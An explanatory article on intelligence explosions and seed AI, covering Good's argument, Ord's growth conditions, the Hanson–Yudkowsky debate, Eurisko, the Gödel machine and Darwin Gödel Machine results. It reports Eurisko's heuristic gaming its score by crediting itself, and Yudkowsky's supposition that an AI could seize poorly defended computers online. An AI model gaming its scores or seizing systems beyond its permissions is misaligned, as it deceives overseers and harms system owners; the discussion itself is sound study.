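# Seed AI and Other Proposed Triggers of an Intelligence Explosion

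## What an intelligence explosion is and how one might start

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in intelligence. It would begin once a mind, or a group of minds, became good enough at making better minds that each gain made the next one larger or brought it sooner. Most writers on the subject envision it leading to superintelligence, a mind or system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They have proposed many triggers, including AI programs that rewrite themselves, AI systems that carry out AI research, faster computer chips, software copies of scanned human brains, genetic and drug enhancement of people, devices that link brains to computers, and large networks of cooperating minds. These routes differ greatly in how fast and how far they could raise intelligence, but the case for each relies on the same short argument.

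### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists two early statements of the idea. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines, once they existed, would before long outstrip human powers, and in 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism by which this could happen. The version that everyone now quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The rest follows in a few steps:

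1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
3. Those machines could design better ones in their turn.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations drop this condition, though Vinge (1993) kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

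Good left the repetition in the third step implicit. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the first round. Humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is better than humans at building machines, so it can build a better machine than humans could, and therefore one better than itself. For the loop to continue beyond this round, each new machine must be a better designer than the last by a worthwhile margin. This follows if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis."

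Chalmers also thinks this thesis is the most promising place for an opponent to attack. If a 10% rise in intelligence yields only a 5% rise in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and the gains keep halving, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. To defend the thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who would design nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing had decades of other people's mathematical logic to build on, and one striking comparison can't establish how much better slightly cleverer designers do on average.

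Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity, such as programming skill, for which a system that has more of it can build systems that have proportionately more still. He regards it as a separate and open question whether an explosion in programming skill would also improve other abilities, such as those in science, warfare or practical wisdom.

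The larger gap for this section is that Good's argument starts with a machine already far above the human level, without an account of how anyone would build it. Good treated that as a separate problem. Much of his paper concerns memory, meaning and how groups of brain cells might work together, because he believed that designers would first have to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess the principles of later machines, which other machines would design.

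Chalmers notes that a system far below the human level could in principle start the loop, if it could improve itself or design a better system. This is the idea behind "seed AI", an AI that begins with modest abilities and is built to understand and rewrite its own design. Chalmers was unsure whether any such system is possible, and his clearest example of a mind that could raise intelligence this way was the human mind.

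### The proposed routes

Vinge, a science-fiction writer, gave the first of two lists that later authors have mostly followed. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

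The philosopher Nick Bostrom described five routes to superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The online discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Four of these match Vinge's, and the new one is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in great detail and running a computer model of it that behaves as the brain would. Bostrom thought brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to produce a superintelligence.

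Both men saw the number of routes as a reason to be confident that one would succeed. A participant in the reading group's next thread, *SRG 4*, objected that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. The objection has some force because, by Vinge's account, three of his four possibilities depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three.

Vinge and Bostrom listed routes to superintelligence, but a route can produce a superintelligence without setting off an explosion. An explosion requires a loop, in which what a route produces goes on to improve the process that produced it. If a century of engineering yielded one enormously capable machine, and neither its builders nor the machine itself could find a way to make a better one, there would be a superintelligence but no explosion.

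Chalmers captures part of this difference by asking whether a method of making minds is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it and get more intelligent minds as a result. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but fails this test, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful for a similar reason: past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Emulated people running on fast hardware might still discover another method that is extendible, in which case emulation would have helped start an intelligence explosion that then continued through the new method.

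Bostrom describes human enhancement in much the same way. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he argued that raising human intelligence would lead machines to overtake people sooner, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science. Enhancement would be a trigger in its own right only if the enhanced people sped up further enhancement, not just AI research.

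A commenter in *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's passage, so that an ultraintelligent person produces even better people, and asked whether the argument still worked. One reply was that a single human, however clever, lacks the time and memory to become expert in every field. Another was that an ultraintelligent wasp might surpass every other wasp at everything wasps do and still be unable to invent a simple computing machine, let alone a better wasp. To make a better successor, a mind therefore needs the specific abilities and tools for that work, even if it far surpasses others of its kind.

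### Four quantities for judging a route

The first question about any route is how much has to happen before its product can do useful work on the next product. Good placed that starting point above the human level. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans are not at a "takeoff" point and cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves, though he thinks the evidence points the other way. The start may also be gradual. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from cases in which humans still do almost all the work to cases in which AI does all of it, and a loop can begin long before humans stop contributing to it.

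The next factor is the gain per cycle, which is how much better each product is than the one before at making its successor. A drug that improved everyone's memory but did nothing for drug research would have a gain of zero.

Another factor is how long one cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He finds that it varies enormously within AI alone. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better pretraining process, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the ordinary software that organises its work, in seconds.

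Finally, an explosion has a ceiling, the level at which improvement stops. Ord gives several reasons why an explosion might stop short of the limits of intelligence itself, where discussions often assume it would halt. Silicon chips may be far from the best possible hardware, and neural networks far from the best possible algorithms. The data may lack what some skills require. The system that starts the explosion may have flaws that end it early. The ceiling also depends on the route. Chalmers expects brains with a biological core to run into limits of speed and architecture, so he regards brain enhancement as at best a first stage.

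To see how much the generation time matters, suppose that each cycle brings a 10% gain and that the gains compound for 25 years.

| Time per cycle | Cycles in 25 years | Ability at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 25 | 10.8 |
| 3 months | 100 | about 13,800 |

A human generation is roughly 25 years. To match the bottom row, a process with cycles that long would have to multiply ability by 13,800 in a single cycle or run for 2,500 years. But short cycles are not enough if the gain per cycle is small. At 1% per cycle, a hundred three-month cycles multiply ability by only 2.7.

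The example assumes that the gain stays at 10%, which is the proportionality thesis again, and that "10% more able" has a definite meaning. Ord shows that the meaning can depend on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A comparison between routes therefore means little unless both are measured on the same scale.

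### Fast growth and vertical growth

People who write about intelligence explosions often draw a curve that bends upwards until it is vertical. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning that the curve passes every finite level before a certain date. This is a stronger claim than faster-than-exponential growth. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, and growth is faster than exponential if that percentage keeps rising without limit. In several recent models of AI research, inspired by economists' equations for the growth of ideas, any growth faster than exponential also reaches a singularity. Ord's main result is that once a model includes the time each cycle takes, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity.

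Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and its improvement in each period equals the square of its present ability. If improvement is continuous, so that every gain immediately contributes to further gains, ability reaches infinity after exactly one period. If improvement instead comes in one step per period, as it must when someone has to finish building a new system before it can help, ability rises from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability remains finite at any given date because only a finite number of steps have occurred and each has added a finite amount. The same holds for every rule of growth as long as the time needed to build each new system is fixed or never falls below some minimum.

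A vertical curve requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must get shorter, and do so fast enough. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the cycles together fit into ten years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. About 12,000 cycles finish in the first ten years, but the number finished by any given date is always finite.

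Ord states the result as a theorem with two conditions, which together are necessary and sufficient for a singularity. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many stages. The gains must also add up without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no singularity, even if the gains grow explosively from cycle to cycle. A singularity still occurs when the gains themselves shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, provided the times shrink even slightly faster than that. In Ord's example of this second case, the first cycle takes one year and the singularity arrives after about a century.

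Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system better, and he expects their gains to run out if the slower parts don't improve too. Each slower loop probably has its own minimum time. He sketches an explosion in phases, assuming that every cycle adds a fixed proportional improvement. Progress begins at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as automation shortens the cycle, becomes a much steeper exponential once the cycle can get no shorter, and then levels off below the ceiling.

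Even with these limits, an explosion could be fast and dangerous. If the generation time could fall no lower than one week, a 10% gain per weekly cycle would still multiply ability by about 140 every year until another limit intervened. Ord himself points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress each year, along with many of the same dangers.

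The result weakens rising growth rates as evidence of a vertical asymptote. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the simpler equations, that pattern would suggest an asymptote, but growth rates can keep rising this way forever without one. The Zeno and boundlessness conditions concern the whole course of the loop, so measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether they hold. Generation times are easier to observe, and Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report theirs.

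## Seed AI: a program designed to redesign itself

Seed AI has the most direct feedback loop of all the routes, because the program redesigns itself. Its builders would help improve it until it could continue without them, with each change making it better at finding the next one. Each cycle might be very short, because it wouldn't require a new chip factory or a new generation of people.

### From the child machine to the seed

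The hope of building such a program is much older than its name. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts that the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, listed self-improvement among the topics to study. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes two statements from 1966, one by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and one by the mathematician John von Neumann. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Von Neumann described a critical size above which machines can build others more complex and capable than themselves, and below which their products degenerate.

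In 1950, Turing had proposed a different shortcut, which was to write a much simpler program that imitates a child's mind and then teach it. He estimated that sixty people working at his own speed would need about fifty years to write a program for an adult mind. Hall estimated that the teaching would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Teaching would fill the sheets and leave the mechanism as it was. Turing expected people to replace a poor mechanism by trying one child machine after another and comparing how well they learned.

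The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do that part as well. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a long, half-finished guide to designing self-enhancing minds, and one of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". A year later, in a mailing list post titled *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term. He defined a seed AI as one that understands and can rewrite its own source code, the text in which programmers write a program. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published his *General Intelligence and Seed AI* the following year.

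Yudkowsky (2002) gave his fullest account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter published in 2007. He defined seed AI by three abilities: self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He described self-understanding as growing in four stages. At first the AI can only tidy up code without changing the method behind it. Next it recognises that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose. Then it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, with the method responsible, which lets it invent and test new methods. Finally, it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace that understanding down to individual lines of code.

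Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement brings no benefit until the builders have already produced a system with some general intelligence, and most of his chapter is about how they might do that. Even then, the young AI would only adjust small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that the programmers supplied. Human creativity would drive nearly all the progress for a long time.

Bostrom adopted the term in *Superintelligence* to distinguish a seed AI, which improves its own architecture, from Turing's child machine, which accumulates content within a more or less fixed one. He required less of the initial program than Yudkowsky had. His seed AI could make its early improvements by trial and error or with help from programmers, and would need to understand its own workings only later. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, is stricter,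 requiring the AI to rewrite itself without human intervention. A project could therefore have a seed AI in Bostrom's sense years before it had one by the wiki's definition.

### How the loop would run

Suppose that a seed AI keeps its memories in one long list and reads through the whole list whenever it needs something. It inspects its own code, finds that these searches take a lot of time, and designs an index that leads straight to the relevant entries. It adds the index to a copy of itself and runs the copy on old problems. If the copy does as well as the original and finishes sooner, the AI adopts the new code and starts looking for another change. Looking for changes also draws on memory, so the AI can now consider more of them in the same time.

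Testing is probably the hardest of these steps. For a program with one task, an engineer can compare speed or error rates before and after a change. Yampolskiy points out that this doesn't work for a general mind, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, making it hard to say whether the new version is better. The AI would also have to check that the change had not altered its goals. Yudkowsky argues on his website that a sufficiently advanced mind would want to check. His example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed. But an AI that wants to keep its goals might still have no reliable way to tell whether a rewrite would preserve them.

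Many ordinary programs change themselves without running this loop. Yampolskiy sorts self-modifying software into three levels. Programs at the first level change without improving, like computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection. Programs at the second level tune their own settings to do better at a fixed task, but their tuning method stays the same. Only programs at the third level, recursive self-improvement, get better at improving themselves.

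An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, illustrates the difference. In Yampolskiy's example, a compiler run on its own code becomes perhaps 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds the gains reach zero. The faster compiler uses the same optimisations as the slower one, so it soon has nothing left to improve. Adding memory falls short of Yampolskiy's definition for a similar reason. An AI that bought more memory would run better, but to satisfy the definition it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

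Yudkowsky distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement by whether the improver itself changes. Human culture has grown faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but he calls this weak self-improvement because the brains that acquire it have stayed much the same. Self-improvement is strong when the gains raise the intelligence that produces the next gains. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, another mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2002) classed ordinary learning as weak. Turing's child machine belongs in the same category.

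This distinction can greatly change how much searching a program must do. Suppose, for illustration, that a program must try 1,000 possible changes, on average, to find one worth keeping. If the changes it keeps improve only its chess, the search never gets easier, and finding 50 useful changes takes 50,000 trials. If each kept change also cuts the trials needed to find the next one by 10%, finding the first 50 takes about 9,950 trials, and even an endless series would take only 10,000.

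That second case assumes a constant supply of good ideas. If the program uses up the easy ones first, and each find makes the next about 11% harder, the two effects cancel and every change takes roughly 1,000 trials again. The program is still getting better at improving itself, but its progress does not speed up. Yampolskiy defines a truly recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns, which excludes this possibility. Whether any system would escape them is the main point in dispute, so a definition should not settle it.

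### What a mind gains from being software

No human has redesigned their own brain. To explain why a program might be able to redesign itself, Yudkowsky gives a long list of advantages that software minds might have over biological ones, and Yampolskiy's list repeats much of it. Some of these advantages would belong to anything that runs on a computer, while others depend on a design that the AI, or someone else, can read and understand.

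| Advantage | Does every software mind have it? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, given enough hardware | Nothing more |
| Copying | Yes | Hardware for each copy |
| Added hardware | In part: it can run faster or in more copies | A design that thinks better, and not just faster, with more computing power |
| Sharing skills and memories directly | Mainly between near-identical copies | Knowledge of how each mind stores them |
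| Access to its own code | It can read and overwrite the files | An understanding of what each part does |
| No evolutionary legacy | No | A design that its makers planned and can reorganise |

Speed is the simplest case. Yudkowsky estimates that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of sequential steps in the same time. This ratio may overstate the gain, because a program might have to use most of that speed to imitate the brain's huge number of parallel connections. Hall calculates that if chips kept improving at the historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person at the same cost. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. Hall adds that a fast mind may still be unable to learn things that are beyond a slow one.

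Computing power can grow much faster than the human brain evolved. Yudkowsky estimates that the capacity of human ancestors' prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, grew sixfold relative to other primates over about five million years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. But he grants that intelligence is more a matter of software than hardware, and that a mind with six times the computing power need not be six times as good at anything.

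According to the argument about evolutionary legacy, evolution can keep a change only if it helps immediately, so it almost never makes two changes that are useful together but harmful apart. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare word a new meaning could allow new proteins, but it would garble every gene that already uses that word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers routinely make such coordinated changes, and an AI could do the same to itself if it consisted of parts with known functions.

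Yudkowsky also expected that designers could give an AI a built-in sense for code, much as people have a built-in sense of sight. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one dot at a time. He thought an AI with such a sense might program better than people long before it matched their general ability. This guess has partly held up. Systems such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can write and update software for long stretches by themselves, as Scientific American reports, but they learned to do so from examples, without a separately designed sense for code.

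Some of the supposed advantages may disappear in a real mind. Yudkowsky counted freedom from boredom among the strengths of computer programs, since a program can polish small details that people find too tedious. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* disputes that an AI would share this strength, arguing that almost any intelligent mind will be able to get bored and will then build a machine, or form a habit, to do the dull work. Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring an AI's traits from those of today's programs, writing that an AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell.

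### One project or a whole economy

Even if a seed AI can keep improving itself, the project that built it might not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this online in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, built by a small team with the right insight, could improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. Hanson expected improvement to come from many small innovations across an economy, with no project leaving the rest behind.

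Hanson begins with tools that people use to improve other tools. When a set of tools can all improve one another, they sometimes improve together in a burst. Most bursts soon end, and he counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagines a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools secret, uses them to make better ones, and emerges with costs so low that it could dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

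Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build ever better tools for their own work. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

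Yudkowsky attributes Engelbart's failure to a lack of what he calls recursivity, the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but did not improve their brains, whereas a seed AI that improves itself becomes a better engineer. Yudkowsky takes the human brain as his precedent rather than farming or industry, which he thinks set too low a standard. He had written in his 2002 chapter that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant, and did not see why AIs should build on their past gains any more than human teams with tools do.

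Hanson lists conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, and Yudkowsky accepts all of them. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins help to secure the next one. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another or use common standards. Hanson notes that our own form of life seems to have wiped out any others that existed on Earth, whereas farming and industry, whose methods spread to competitors, produced much smaller gaps. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs, which would deny rivals the means to catch up.

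Neither precedent is strong evidence. Engelbart's loop relied on people whose abilities stayed fixed, so its failure is weak evidence about a loop in which the engineer itself improves. The human brain did outclass its rivals, but chimpanzees could not study and copy its design, whereas an AI project's rivals could read its papers and hire its researchers. Much therefore depends on how compact the key design insights are. If a few pages of design separate a mediocre AI from a brilliant one, a single team could find those pages first and keep them secret. If the difference lies in thousands of adjustments, large stores of data and many chips, a single team would have to match much of the outside world's output by itself.

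### Would it run out of steam?

Critics of seed AI have also argued that any self-improvement loop would stop early, whoever owned it. Hall reports that AI and cognitive science researchers use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. The term comes from decades in which one learning program after another, including Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, started well and then stalled.

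Hall sets out three arguments that open-ended self-improvement is a fallacy. First, every intelligent animal has a limit on what it can learn, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Second, AI researchers had tried for half a century to build an open-ended learner and had not succeeded. Third, a learner can generalise from limited experience only if its assumptions favour some explanations over others. Stronger assumptions make it learn faster within its range but narrow that range. A seed AI might swap one set of assumptions for another, but it would need further assumptions to decide when to swap.

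Hall nonetheless concludes that a program could keep improving itself. He argues that the failures all involve brains or programs below some threshold, and that evolution shows a search need not stall, since by the logic of the bootstrap fallacy it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds the example of science most persuasive. Individual scientists forget things and die, but the scientific community shows no sign of an upper limit on what it can learn, and people who could build one human-level machine could build a machine that imitates the whole community. He guesses that the threshold may lie slightly above the intelligence of the average person, since research tends to require an IQ of about 140.

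That guess has little support, and Hall's main argument answers only the claim that improvement must stop, not the question of how fast it goes. Even if science has no ceiling, a hard problem may take centuries to solve. Hall also distinguishes the ability to build a machine as intelligent as oneself from the ability to build a more intelligent one. People might be able to build a machine equal to themselves, and that machine might be able to build another at the same level, without either being able to build a smarter one.

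Scientists also learn from measurements and experiments, which take time however fast the scientist thinks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes a broader version of this objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that ability always comes from a brain together with a body, an environment, and the tools and knowledge of a civilisation, so a better brain soon meets limits outside itself.

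Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* makes a similar case using an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, so each generation helps design the next. This self-improving loop already exists and has produced steady growth with no explosion. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, progress would soon depend on making hardware and generating energy, which would require improving the whole economy.

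The Intel example has the same weakness as Engelbart's. The human designers are an essential part of the loop, and they don't improve from one chip to the next. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) expect a positive feedback loop because an AI that improves itself improves the intelligence doing the work. Vinding's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. He observes that many engines and power plants already run at 15–40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so no amount of intelligence could double that figure more than a couple of times. This limits what a superintelligence could get out of a power plant, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit on how far better algorithms could go on the same computers, and a seed AI needs only better algorithms to keep improving itself.

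The philosopher David Thorstad puts more weight on diminishing returns. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, and that defenders of an intelligence explosion need strong evidence that AI would be an exception. Yampolskiy finds the same pattern in existing self-improving software, which makes the easy improvements early and then makes rarer and smaller gains.

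Yudkowsky replies by considering the whole chain of improvements instead of any single one. He compares the process to climbing a ladder. Each gain in intelligence reveals new possible improvements, and the loop continues if those are enough to reach the next rung. A small change could then have very large effects if it sets off a long series of others. This explains how returns could hold up, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2002 that nobody had any idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast progress would be beyond that point. In the made-up example above, the outcome depended on whether the searcher improved by more or less than 11% for each idea it used up. Whether real returns are high enough has to be measured, and studies of returns to AI research have since tried to do so.

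### Trained networks do not fit the picture

Yudkowsky imagined seed AI as a program whose makers wrote its parts and knew what they were for. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks. Programmers write a fairly short program that sets up a network and trains it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps that tend to reduce the network's errors. Nearly everything the network can do is encoded in the weights, which no person wrote and nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code.

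If such a network inspected its own source code, it would learn how its makers trained it but almost nothing about why it gives a particular answer. Researchers have traced some of the workings of trained networks but cannot explain most of what a large one does. An older version of the LessWrong entry on seed AI suggested that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms might have a much harder time improving themselves than a system built for self-modification from the start.

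People can copy a neural network, speed it up and run it on more machines, as they can with any software, but the network mostly lacks the advantages that require a legible design. It can overwrite its own weights, but it has little basis for choosing new values without an understanding of what the weights do. Training doesn't solve the problem of legacy either, because it proceeds, like evolution, through small changes that bring immediate improvement and never through planned reorganisation.

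The network could still improve its weights by training on new data, but this is the weak kind of self-improvement because the training procedure doesn't change. For the strong kind, it would have to improve the procedure by writing better training code, choosing better data or designing a better architecture, and then train a new network. It would be doing the work of human AI researchers, with little more insight than they have into how the new network works internally. Yampolskiy calls a process direct when the system makes every modification itself, and indirect when it involves several parties, such as an AI and a human scientist. Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to eventually improve itself directly. Work on today's networks is indirect, since people and AI systems both contribute to the next model.

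On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete and says the theory in his 2002 chapter is not useful for building an AI. The three abilities in his definition do not depend on that theory, and an AI that trained its successors could in principle acquire all of them. But each cycle would take far longer than editing a line of code. According to Ord, designing a better pretraining process takes months. The AI would also have to judge its successor mainly by testing its behavior, and might not be able to tell whether the successor shared its goals.

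## Programs that have changed their own code

Programs that alter their own rules have existed since the 1970s, and some now rewrite much of their own code. None is a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, but several have carried out part of the loop of recursive self-improvement. They differ in how much of themselves they can change and in how they or their builders determine whether a change is an improvement.

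### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". It stored them in the same format as the ideas they applied to, so one heuristic could examine another and then narrow it, broaden it or write a new one. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when the heuristic helped to find something valuable. Eurisko's best-known success was designing the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981. It won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules.

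Eurisko still relied heavily on Lenat. He reviewed the results after about every twelve hours of computing, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win. The scores were also easy to game. One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum score because, Lenat found, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Eurisko eventually stopped producing useful new heuristics. Lenat concluded that it lacked everyday knowledge of the world, and he spent the following decades encoding such knowledge in a project called Cyc.

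In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that needs no human judge. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment, and with a utility function, a formal measure of what it should maximise. Part of the code is a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs. The machine makes a rewrite only after the searcher finds a proof that it would raise expected utility. The machine may rewrite anything, and Schmidhuber's retrospective *2006* (2007) notes that this includes the proof searcher.

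Before rewriting its code, the machine has to prove that doing so now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. This is why Schmidhuber can claim that every rewrite is globally optimal and that the machine never gets stuck with a merely decent design. But the guarantee covers only what the machine can prove from its axioms, so the machine would pass over a very useful change if it could not prove the benefit.

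Requiring proof that a change is beneficial before making it would rule out nearly every change to a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Even a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help such an agent, may help in one set-up and confuse it in another, depending on the task and how the model was trained. Proving the benefit in advance would mean deducing from axioms how a model with billions of weights will respond to the new tool. It is far easier to add the tool and count how many tasks the agent then solves.

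### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built their system on that idea. It begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. The agent may edit its scaffold, but the language model inside it stays frozen. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads logs of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one improvement.
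3. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The system favours parents that score well and have few working children. Under the published formula, a childless agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of them, and five times as likely as an equally good agent with four children. Any agent without a perfect score can still be chosen, so the system can return to a design that looked poor at first. Two of the changes that led to the best agent on one benchmark temporarily lowered the score.

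The starting agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were ordinary engineering. The agent began to view selected lines of a file, replace single passages, reject solutions that changed only the tests, and have a model choose among several attempts.

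Three control versions help separate self-improvement from plain trial and error. The starting scores for the columns below were 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the 50-task Polyglot sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | New agents still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
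| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| No archive, latest agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The second row is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. In that test, the agents improved but the program modifying them did not, and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. At most 11 points therefore came from agents getting better at modifying agents. The last column gives more direct evidence that they did get better at it, because a larger share of the full system's new agents worked at all.

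Even those 11 points are uncertain. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. On the Polyglot sample, the gap between the first two rows is five tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with little variation, but they report no repeats for the controls.

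Some of the gains carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer Anthropic model, solved 59.5% of the tasks inside the agent evolved on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% inside the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when two Claude models were used in place of o3-mini.

OpenHands, an open-source agent that people had designed around the same version of Claude, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The loop had thus brought a deliberately bare agent to about the level that human engineers had already reached with that model. The best proprietary agents scored higher, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would have caught up with them.

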